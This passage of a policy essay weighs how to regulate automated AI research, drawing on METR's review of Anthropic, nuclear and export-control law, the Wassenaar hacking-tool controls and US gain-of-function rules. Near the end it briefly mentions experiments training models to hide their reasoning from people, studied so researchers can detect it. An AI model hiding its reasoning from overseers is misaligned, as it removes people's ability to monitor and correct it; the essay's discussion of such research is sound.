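Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR quotes the company's explanation that the information could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's private estimates were less reassuring than its public ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the document, the company added that the speedup might plausibly be more than 2, although it thought its central estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

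Progress can also speed up while present danger remains low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. The evidence for some speedup at Anthropic is now fairly good, but it comes mostly from tasks with clear answers at a single company.

### Will the gains compound?

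A one-off doubling of research speed would shorten the time available for defences. If each new model also speeds up the research behind the next, that time could keep shrinking. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what METR's result would imply about this feedback loop.

A model's overall ability depends on both training compute and better methods. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or about four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. This is close to the twelvefold gain that some Anthropic staff informally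 report, but Cotra stresses that the real number could be much higher or lower.

Better AI does more research, but each new improvement takes more research to find. We can see why the balance between these two effects matters so much in a simple model where AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If we define software quality as the amount of useful AI work a company gets from those chips, doubling it also doubles the research effort.

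Let r be the number of doublings of software quality that one doubling of research effort yields. Suppose too that each doubling makes the next one need twice as much work, which is what it means to set diminishing returns to 1. After a doubling, the AI researchers get through the work 2^r times as fast, but there is twice as much of it. So:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1−r)

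If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, it takes about 1.23 times as long. Starting from a first doubling that takes six months, the results are:

| Doubling | Months if r = 1.2 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 5.2 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Third | 4.5 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| Fifth | 3.4 | 6.0 | 13.8 |
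| Tenth | 1.7 | 6.0 | 39.0 |
| All ten together | 35 | 60 | 182 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. They take just under three years if r is 1.2 and about 15 years if r is 0.7. In the faster case, the model allows any number of doublings within 46 months, though in reality some physical limit would stop the process first.

METR's finding does not show which column is more accurate. Progress can speed up for a while even if r is below 1, because people are still handing more tasks to AI and companies are still buying chips. The table assumes that AI does all the tasks and that the supply of chips has stopped growing. A high r would strengthen the case for setting limits in advance, because regulators would have less and less time to react. If r is low, they could wait longer for evidence, although even the slowest column begins with several doublings in under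 three years.

### Work that does not speed up

The table assumes that AI can do every part of the research. If it can't, the slow parts hold back the rest. Suppose AI makes 90% of the work ten times as fast and leaves the other 10% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 9 days for the first part and 10 for the second:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 10) = 1 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 5.3

If AI instantly did the work that takes up 90 days of a 100-day project, the rest would still take 10 days, so the speedup would be at most tenfold. The slow part might be a meeting where people choose the next project, or an experiment that has to run for a fixed time. This helps explain why an eightfold increase in code can produce a much smaller increase in research.

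The calculation assumes that researchers do the same mix of work as before, but they can change how they work to suit the new tools. When code takes little effort to write, for example, they might try several versions of an experiment instead of arguing about which one to write. Kwa points out that if coding had been half of the job and the other half had been a strict bottleneck, researchers could have used at most twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much. Either they found uses for the extra code, or much of it had little value.

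Compute for experiments is more likely to be a lasting bottleneck. An agent can suggest a thousand changes to a training method in an afternoon, but the company needs chips to find out which ones work. Many methods also behave differently in large models than in small ones, so tests on small models can mislead. Anthropic says that chip production, electricity or network capacity could limit progress more than intelligence does, but it considers a stall unlikely because the trends it measures have not yet begun to flatten.

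However, Kwa estimates that compute triples every year. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would multiply the inputs to research by about 1.6 a year even if AI never improved. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes, so readers have to take METR's conclusion largely on trust.

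A compute bottleneck would reassure regulators and also give them a way to slow automated research. They could limit the chips available for experiments without having to judge what each agent was doing. This limit would achieve less if good ideas mattered more than experiments.

### Slow institutions and early rules

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) raise a different objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They think AI's effects on society will arrive at the pace that people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended ones. They would put more effort into making society resilient to AI's harms, which they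 consider the most neglected defence.

Their argument is persuasive for fields like medicine, where a hospital may take years to adopt a tool that already works. It is less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal with a better hacking model doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to change. Slow institutions may even make the oversight problem worse, since regulators are institutions too. Seventeen of Field's 25 interviewees worried that AI would advance faster than institutions could understand it and respond.

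Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie proposal to regulate companies rather than models, takes the possibility of very fast progress seriously but opposes strict rules for now. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, written in early 2026, Ball describes a range of outcomes. At the low end, noticeably better models arrive every one or two months instead of every three or four. At the high end, automated research leads to superintelligence within a few months to two years. Ball thinks something in between is most likely, and that policymakers should pay attention even to the low end.

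Ball doubts that officials could write good safety standards for AI-built models today and thinks that a bad standard could make companies less safe. Better AI will also change which safeguards are possible, so a detailed rule could soon be out of date. For now, Ball would leave the technical decisions to the companies and have independent experts check that they keep their promises.

Ball sees AI companies as roughly like a retailer that could publish any profit figure it liked because nobody audited its accounts. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but creates no trusted body to decide whether they have complied. Within a day of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a campaign group called The Midas Project accused the company of breaking the law, and the two sides were left to argue about it online. Early drafts of SB 53 and New York's RAISE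 Act required audits, but legislators removed those provisions. Ball thinks that was probably right, because the drafts had not settled who would do the audits or who would check the auditors.

Ball wrote the essay nine months before METR published its assessment. METR's work at Anthropic was close to the kind of outside check Ball wanted, and it showed how much such a check can reveal and how much a company can still keep from the public. The objection to early standards applies most strongly to rules on how companies test or secure a model that AI helped build. A waiting period would require less technical judgement, since officials would mainly have to check that enough days had passed, but they would still have to decide which models and research it covers.

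## How do nuclear and export rules control a process?

Nuclear and export law both contain process controls, which are rules on how something is made, or on the know-how for making it, rather than on the finished product. The drafters of these laws have spent decades deciding which work a rule should cover. The nuclear rules had an advantage because the process they cover needs unusual equipment. A 2013 attempt to control the know-how behind hacking tools lacked that advantage, and the United States later renegotiated it.

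### Selling a plant that the buyer cannot copy

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that fuels most reactors and some bombs. Enrichment raises that share, to around 5% for a typical power reactor and around 90% for a weapon. Reprocessing recovers plutonium from used reactor fuel by chopping up the fuel, dissolving it in nitric acid and separating the plutonium chemically. Both processes have civilian uses but can also produce material for a bomb.

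The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of governments that control nuclear exports, sets the main international rules on selling this equipment in its *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023). The group's "trigger list" includes enrichment and reprocessing plants and any equipment "especially designed or prepared" for them, as well as nuclear material. A country without nuclear weapons normally has to accept international inspections of all its peaceful nuclear material before it can buy anything on the list.

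Enrichment and reprocessing exports face extra conditions. For example, the buyer must fully comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and promise never to use the equipment for explosives. A supplier of an enrichment plant should also seek a binding promise that the plant will not enrich uranium above 20%, and should try to design it so that it can't. For established enrichment methods, suppliers should avoid handing over design and manufacturing knowledge, so that the buyer can run the plant but ideally cannot copy it.

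If the buyer does build a copy, it still needs the original supplier's consent to export it. The rule covers plants that use the same or similar physical or chemical processes, so the buyer can't avoid it by changing the design. The group also decided to apply its rules for established enrichment methods to a new method starting just before someone deploys a prototype, which leaves partners free to work together on the early research.

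In the United States, helping a foreign enrichment programme can require a licence even if no equipment leaves the country. According to Department of Energy guidance, Americans have a general authorisation to share many kinds of nuclear know-how with listed countries, but "sensitive nuclear technology" needs case-by-case approval. The regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, applies that requirement to any foreign country or entity, including close allies. The 2012 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations defined sensitive nuclear technology as non-public information important to designing, building, running or maintaining a plant for enrichment, reprocessing or making heavy water.

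Another US rule comes closer to what a law on AI research might need. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces trade regulations, anyone who does civilian research specifically related to enrichment or reprocessing must report it to the Bureau of Industry and Security, even if the research involves no nuclear material. (Work that the government funds or controls is exempt.) The duty begins with the research, before there is anything to weigh or ship. But people who do enrichment research usually know that they are doing it, and so that they have to report it. A software engineer who fixes a data-processing program, by contrast, may not know whether the fix will be used to train a future model.

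### Most of the work comes early

Physicists measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU):

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are their shares of uranium-235. Suppose a plant starts with natural uranium at 0.711% and leaves 0.3% in the waste. To make 1 kg of uranium at 90%, it needs about 218.2 kg of feed and leaves 217.2 kg of waste:

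(1 × 1.76) + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869) ≈ 193 SWU

Now suppose the plant enriches uranium to 5% first, then to 90%. Making a kilogram of 90% uranium requires 20.8 kg of 5% uranium, which takes 150 SWU to produce, at 7.2 SWU per kilogram. Enriching it from 5% to 90% takes only 43 SWU more, if the leftovers from this second stage are as rich as natural uranium and the plant reuses them as feed.

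| Enrichment reached | Amount needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work done so far | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.8 kg | 150 SWU | 78% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 177 SWU | 92% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

Most of the unwanted material in uranium enrichment comes out early. About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. If a plant lost none of them, it would need to remove about 860 of the other atoms to reach 5% uranium-235, and only about 130 more to reach 90%.

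A plant that can do 10,000 SWU a year would need about 176 days to make 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium, 39 days if it started with enough uranium at 5%, and 14 days if it started with enough at 20%. Rearranging the machines might add some time. Inspectors who looked only for weapons-grade uranium would therefore discover the problem very late, so they also need to know how much low-enriched uranium a country holds and how fast its plants could enrich it further. Uranium at the guidelines' 20% limit needs only 8% of the work it takes to enrich natural uranium to 90%, which helps explain why suppliers also try to stop buyers from copying the plant.

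### A data centre is not an enrichment plant

Automating AI research involves a similar early effort. A company that has trained a strong coding model and bought the chips to run it for customers already has much of what it needs for automated research. It can move those chips to research without building anything. This is an argument for monitoring a company's models and computing power before it starts to automate much of its research.

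Still, the nuclear calculation depends on a formula that everyone accepts, and nobody has an equivalent for AI research. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could give only a wide range for how much faster the company was improving its models. A regulator who knew exactly how many chips a company had would still not know how close it was to automating its research.

Inspectors can also take a sample of uranium and measure how enriched it is. This helps show what a plant is for, because the same kind of centrifuge can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. Computing leaves no physical sample to test. A chip running an agent for a hospital's software team does the same kind of arithmetic as one running an agent that designs a training run. To tell them apart, someone would have to look at the agent's instructions, code or results.

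Uranium enrichment overlaps with ordinary industry in places. Companies separate the isotopes of other elements for medicine and research, sometimes with similar equipment, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group advises governments that some of these plants need essentially the same protection as uranium enrichment plants. Such overlap is unusual in the nuclear industry, whereas almost all the equipment for automated AI research is also used for ordinary computing.

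Governments can ask how a buyer plans to use goods that have both nuclear and ordinary uses. An archived version of the *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* advises suppliers to consider whether a buyer will use the goods for research on an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The sale prompts this question and gives officials a stated purpose to check, but a company makes no sale when it moves its own chips from serving customers to doing research.

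Enrichment equipment also has few suppliers, which lets a small group of governments control most of the trade. Advanced chips have few suppliers too, and existing chip controls rely on this. Software abilities can spread more quickly than equipment or chips. In June 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Sivesind (2026) reports in *Alert* that it performed about as well as one of Anthropic's most restricted models on targeted tests of finding software flaws. Finding flaws is a much narrower skill than AI research, so this result is only weak evidence about how quickly research ability would spread.

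### What export law means by "technology"

US export law controls listed items and extends to the knowledge of how to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. It can be a blueprint, a formula or a conversation. "Development" covers all stages before serial production, including design research and testing prototypes. "Production" covers the later stages, such as manufacturing, assembly and quality checks. If a future AI model were a listed item, most of the research behind it would count as development.

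The law controls only the part of that information that is "required", meaning "peculiarly responsible" for getting the product to the controlled level of performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security illustrates this with a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Methods A, B and C can make a version that runs at 399 MHz, and adding methods D and E gets it to 400 MHz. Only D and E count as "required" technology, although a manufacturer needs all five methods to make the 400 MHz version.

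The same test would be hard to apply to AI. Suppose the government listed every model that can complete at least half of a standard set of AI research tasks. A company's methods A, B and C produce a model that completes 45%. If a new method D takes the next model to 55%, then D is required technology. But the company might instead reach 55% by using A, B and C again with three times the computing power. It could then argue that it had nothing to license, because no new method took the model past 50%. The government might reply that knowing how to train on so many chips is itself required technology. Developers often improve models by adding compute, so this dispute would probably be common.

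General-purpose tools are also hard to control, because many entries on the control list cover only things that are "specially designed" for a purpose. The bureau's example is a garage door opener, which could send a signal to an explosive charge but has no properties special to that job, so it does not count. Software is excluded if the developer made it for general use, with no particular controlled product in mind, and has documents from the time of development to prove it. The maker of a general coding model could try the same defence, but it would fail if the company's own plans described the model as an AI researcher.

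All of this depends on a listed end product. The Bureau of Industry and Security no longer lists model weights, so a training method can't be "required" for a listed model.

### Telling a colleague can be an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This "deemed export" rule does not apply to US permanent residents or to certain protected groups, such as refugees.

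The Bureau of Industry and Security treats deemed exports as transfers of information, separate from access to equipment. A foreign scientist doesn't need a licence just to enter a high-security laboratory or operate a controlled machine there. Learning to run the machine doesn't require one either, because "use" technology for this equipment must cover all six of operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing it. But the scientist may need a licence if a colleague shares unpublished details of how to design or build the machine.

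If a frontier model were listed and officials applied the same distinction, a foreign researcher at an AI company could use the model to design experiments without a licence, but a colleague would need one to explain to that researcher how the company had trained it. This is almost the opposite of what a rule on AI R&D automation is for, because it would restrict the sharing of know-how while leaving people free to automate research.

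The US government has also used export powers to block access to models directly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. SecureWorld's *Mythos 5 Export Ban Signals New Rules for AI Vulnerability Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic turned off both models for every customer, saying it could not reliably tell which users were eligible. The order covered work inside the company, but it restricted people by nationality, which has little to do with whether they were automating AI research.

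### The exemption for published research

US export controls do not apply to published information, or to technology and software from "fundamental research" if the researchers intend to publish it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons, but they can let a sponsor check a paper for the sponsor's trade secrets or briefly delay publication to protect a patent.

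Exempting published work makes practical sense because a licence can't keep a foreign reader from a method already in a journal. The wider exemption also means a university laboratory does not need a licence every time a foreign student joins a discussion about unpublished results. The nuclear guidelines have similar exceptions for public information and basic scientific research.

When a company or university decides to keep a result secret, the exemption ends and the technology can fall under the export rules, as the Bureau of Industry and Security notes. This would suit a rule on AI research in one respect, because most university work would be exempt, while the many top methods that frontier companies keep to themselves would not. But a company could free a powerful training method from control by publishing it, which would give it to everyone. The exemption also concerns where information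 goes, while a limit on automated research concerns what companies do with their agents. A company could publish all its findings while its agents worked as fast as before.

### The control on hacking know-how

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries, 41 in 2015, that agree on common lists of weapons and sensitive goods to control. In 2013 it added systems that create, deliver or communicate with "intrusion software", and technology for developing such software, but not the software itself. Intrusion software avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections to take or change data, or to make the computer run instructions from outside.

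The US government's version, proposed in the Federal Register (2015), would have required exporters to get a licence for every country except Canada. The proposal's controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation" of computers. This made it one of the clearest attempts to control software research that needs no rare machine or special material.

Almost 300 comments followed. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), most made at least one of three complaints: that the wording covered more than its drafters intended, that it required licences for ordinary security work, and that the control on development technology could cripple legitimate research.

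Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, commented that the rule would have covered tools used for defense. Defenders often run captured malware in a sealed environment, called a sandbox, to see what it does. A sandbox is specially designed to communicate with intrusion software, so it would have fallen under the rule. So would programs that test for a flaw by automatically generating an attack on it. A tool that rescues files from ransomware, which locks up a victim's data for money, might also have been covered, because it may work by breaking into the ransomware.

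Officials had tried to reassure researchers that they could still exchange malware samples. Bratus replied that samples were not enough, because researchers also have to explain how an attack works and how to produce variants of it. Officials would have controlled the technical details needed to exploit a flaw reliably, but not information about finding it. Software makers care most about flaws that an attacker can exploit reliably. Many of Bratus's students were foreign nationals, and companies often shared information with his group under confidentiality agreements. The exemption for published research would not have covered conversations about that information, and the deemed export rule could have required licences for them.

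Not everyone agreed with the critics. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) maintained that the controls did not restrict researching, developing or selling software exploits. The digital rights group EFF (2015) blamed much of the trouble on the American version, which it thought went much further than Britain's. But US officials eventually decided that rewriting their own proposal was not enough, and returned to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to change the international text. This suggests that the original wording was at least part of the problem, as Bratus had argued about the phrase "communicate with".

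Bratus also objected that a rule against automated tools could hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders have to protect whole organisations and depend on automation to find and fix flaws at scale. A limit on automated AI research might similarly slow safety work, if agents had become good at finding faults in other models. Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to avoid this by covering only capabilities research, but that is hard to separate from safety research.

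### What the amendments changed

Wassenaar members agreed on three main changes in December 2017. They narrowed the entries for hardware and software to tools for "command and control", a description closer to how attackers use them. They excluded technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. They also excluded products that only deliver basic software updates.

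The United States adopted the changes in an October 2021 rule and added an exception that lets companies export these tools to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception is limited for many foreign government buyers, and it doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's permission. Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022) gives the final starting date as 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months, so it would halve about twelve times in that period.

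The amended rule depends more on who receives a tool and why than on what the tool can do. In security work, the recipient and purpose are often possible to check. Researchers responding to an attack, for example, send information to identifiable people who are responsible for fixing the damage. An exclusion for AI safety research would be harder to check, because the results might never leave the company.

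## How is dangerous biological research controlled?

Biology offers the closest precedent for regulating research by what it might produce. US officials consider how an experiment could change an organism, such as by making a virus spread more easily, and deny federal funding to some experiments on that basis. Research that gives an organism a new or stronger ability is called gain-of-function research, and the Center for Health Security (2025) notes that much of it is not high risk. The disputes are mainly about experiments that could make a pathogen more contagious or more deadly.

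### From recombinant DNA to a funding pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, which produces recombinant DNA. Some worried about what they might create and called for a halt to certain experiments until scientists had discussed the risks. At a 1975 conference at Asilomar, in California, attendees agreed that most of the work could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger. The following year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this idea.

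The guidelines still apply, and NIH (2026) describes them as a condition of its funding in a comparison of its current and proposed rules. An institution that does this research must have a biosafety committee and register the committee with NIH. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, institutions must report significant accidents within 30 days and some exposures immediately. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a replacement for the guidelines that would also cover unmodified organisms that cause human disease.

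Good containment does not stop someone from misusing a published result. In 2012 the US government began separate oversight of "dual-use research of concern", which is research that someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. In October 2014 it also stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments while it worked out a policy. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a record kept by the US health department's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, lists two affected projects that NIH had already funded. Their money went to other work within the same grants.

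### The review panel and the lists

The health department replaced the pause with a review panel in 2017. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, funding agencies had to send the department any proposal "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". The department then examined the risks and benefits. The agencies first judged which proposals met this test, so the panel saw only the ones they referred.

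In May 2024 the United States Government (2024) merged the earlier rules into one policy with two categories. Category 1 covered dual-use research. Officials assessed a project's risk only if it involved both a listed organism or toxin and a listed experimental outcome. Category 2 covered work that could create or enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential. The University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* defines such a pathogen as one that could probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause at least moderate disease.

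Laboratories had a year, until 6 May 2025, to prepare for the policy. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order to replace it. That order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), required agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and to suspend it elsewhere. It gave officials 120 days to write new rules, but they took more than 14 months.

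During that time, NIH's *Implementation Update* told grant holders to search their projects for work the order might cover. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, counts 40 paused projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis.

### The 2026 ban

The current rules are in the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July. The policy has no list of organisms. It covers any biological agent that can cause harm, and names seven outcomes:

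- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules;
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
- making it resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent.

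The government restricts research that could lead to an outcome on the list only if the research could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. It will not fund a project that meets that condition and seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving a listed outcome. If the outcome is only a possibility, the project counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency can fund it after an independent review.

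### One experiment, step by step

Suppose a university team asks NIH for money to test a new antiviral drug on a bird flu virus. The team plans to grow the live virus with the drug present and measure how well the drug slows its growth. A resistant form of the virus might appear during the test, and resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes.

The lead scientist first decides whether the rules cover the project and attests to the answer in writing. Under the policy, an outcome counts as possible if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". Resistance meets that test here, so the lead scientist declares the project potentially dangerous. A university committee of at least five qualified people with no conflicts of interest then helps write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. A designated university official certifies the application.

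NIH has to check the declaration and look for risky projects that applicants failed to declare. If it wants to fund the drug study, it asks the university for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. Both go to a new review body, whose members must include experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. The body should make a recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases, and NIH then decides.

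The policy requires the plan to change the experiment itself to ensure that the team does no dangerous gain-of-function research. Better locks and air filters are not enough. The team might switch to a weakened strain of the virus, or agree to destroy the samples at the first sign of resistance. NIH can add other conditions, such as stronger cybersecurity or a warning to the journal before the team submits a paper.

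| Version of the drug study | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Test the drug on a single viral protein, with no live virus | The lead scientist attests that the rules do not cover it |
| Grow live virus with the drug, when resistance might appear | Independent review, and changes to the experiment |
| Breed a dangerous resistant virus on purpose | No federal funding |

Once the work starts, the university committee checks it at least once a year. If a dangerous resistant virus appears anyway, the lead scientist must stop at once and tell the university and NIH within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise or report such a result can lose the grant and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. The university can face the same penalties. It must also accept that its compliance matters to the government's decision to pay. This makes it easier to sue the university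 under the law against defrauding the government if it makes a false declaration.

In practice, the drug study would probably have to wait. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects paused until the agency publishes its own guidance and the review body exists. The guidance was due by 17 November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page of regulatory updates, still listed it as pending in mid-November.

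### Vague terms and missing reports

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* presents the policy as a "single, clear standard", but many scientists disagree. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. One of them, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, told reporters that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict. Both are possible because the policy gives no figure for a "substantial risk" or a "non-trivial likelihood", so two scientists could in good faith put the same drug study in different classes.

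The paused tuberculosis projects suggest that broad wording can affect research that has little to do with the original concern. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Huxiu reports that officials also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

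Under the 2017 framework, the problem was that little research reached the panel. ASPR's *Research Reviews* lists four projects for the whole time the framework was in effect. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, criticizes the panel for letting almost all of them proceed unmodified. It also criticizes the panel for never reviewing coronavirus experiments that NIH funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH officials have maintained that this work fell outside the definition. The low count alone doesn't show whether dangerous projects were rare or agencies failed to refer them.

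The Wuhan work also showed the weakness of relying on researchers to report their own results. EcoHealth Alliance, a US non-profit, held the NIH grant and worked with Chinese scientists. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an account by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know based on documents it obtained from NIH, describes a progress report that arrived a month late. In that report and a follow-up letter, EcoHealth revealed that nine months earlier its partners had built two chimeric viruses, which combine parts of different viruses.

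The 2026 policy tries to catch such omissions by letting the review body audit up to a quarter of all "not covered" declarations each year. These audits could catch a scientist who misjudged a plan, but they would be less useful against one who did something that was not in the plan.

Defenders of review answer that it changes how scientists design experiments, so counting rejected projects misses most of its effect. A scientist who expects a long review has good reason to choose a safer strain before applying. The two grants from the 2014 pause offer some support for this, since the scientists kept their funding but had to spend it on different work. In January 2026, GAO found that health department agencies also assess an applicant's safety measures and can refuse to fund a project if they can't reduce its risks. It also found that the department does not always share key information about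 these reviews with the public. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how many experiments changed because of review, or how many scientists would have chosen the safer design anyway.

### Private laboratories

The ban applies to federal money. A university that takes federal money must report its privately funded gain-of-function work to the government each year, but the policy does not forbid that work. A company with no federal life-science funding is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, and warned that not doing so might affect its chances of getting federal money later.

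The 2025 order asked for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, and a proposal for any new laws the strategy needed. In July 2026 the United States Government still planned to have a working group explore the options, and acknowledged that stopping all such research would take legislation.

Separate federal rules govern who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous organisms and toxins. These rules apply to private laboratories too, regardless of who funds the work. They start from a list of materials, much as export controls start from a list of chips. The US government has found it easier to regulate private laboratories based on the organisms they hold than on the results their research might produce.

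### Would this work for AI research?

Officials could also sort AI experiments by expected outcome. They might list experiments that train a model to run a whole research project unaided or to hide its reasoning from people. Some safety researchers would need exceptions. They might train a small model to hide its reasoning so they can learn how to detect this in a larger one, just as a drug developer may need to study resistance. Reviewers would have to decide what counts as a substantial risk, with less experience than biologists have.

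The penalty would be harder to copy for AI. NIH can set conditions because it funds scientists, and a five-year funding ban could close a university laboratory. Frontier AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers. The government could put conditions in its own contracts with them, but a company could give up the contract and continue the research. Lawmakers would need to pass a statute that applied directly to private research, which the US has not yet done for biology.

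Biology also has a fairly clear point at which an idea becomes a physical danger. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity on a government list. The main restrictions begin when someone proposes to make the organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that, for now, the government will monitor the use of AI in biology. AI research has no later laboratory step where a regulator could intervene, because running the code can produce the dangerous model.

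AI research could also involve too many experiments for people to review each one. Suppose a company's agents run 2,000 a day. If each needed a 90-day review, 180,000 experiments would be waiting at any time. Even a half-hour check of each would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 full-time reviewers for one company. Most of the experiments would be small changes to settings that no one needs to examine. The company could have a model pick out the risky ones, but it would then be relying on AI to decide which AI research people review.

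Biology reviewers assess the whole project covered by a grant, which may include years of experiments. An AI regulator could likewise review research programmes or the largest training runs instead of every experiment, which would keep the number of reviews manageable. But AI agents that choose what to try next can move far from the approved plan within weeks. Biologists have a duty to stop and report when the risk changes, and an equivalent duty in AI research would therefore matter more than the original approval.

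That duty depends on someone noticing the change. The team in the drug study can test its samples for resistance, but progress in AI often comes from many small improvements, and a company may not see their combined effect until it trains a large model. If 50 experiments each led to a 2% gain in training efficiency, and the gains multiplied, training would become about 2.7 times as efficient (1.02⁵⁰ ≈ 2.7). A reviewer who looked at the experiments one at a time could reasonably approve all 50.

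## How have companies and lawmakers defined the threshold?

Companies that set thresholds for automated research mostly look at the total effect of improvements, because many small ones can each look harmless but together transform a model. They ask how much of the research their models could do without people, or how fast the models are improving. They publish the answers in safety frameworks, which name dangerous abilities and the precautions for each. Lawmakers have written much less. Some require companies to assess the risks of using their own models, but none has set a threshold for how much automation is too much.

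### Anthropic's two tests

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company's models meet its threshold if they pass either a replacement test or an acceleration test.

Models pass the replacement test if they could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The test concerns capability, so models could pass it even if Anthropic kept its whole staff.

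The acceleration test is a speed rule with a condition about the cause. It has four parts:

- Anthropic observes, or expects, AI capabilities overall to improve at double the usual rate.
- The rate is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
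- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to speed up even more.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which training compute triples and methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years multiply to 81 times. At any other speed s, the gain in a year is:

yearly gain = 9^s

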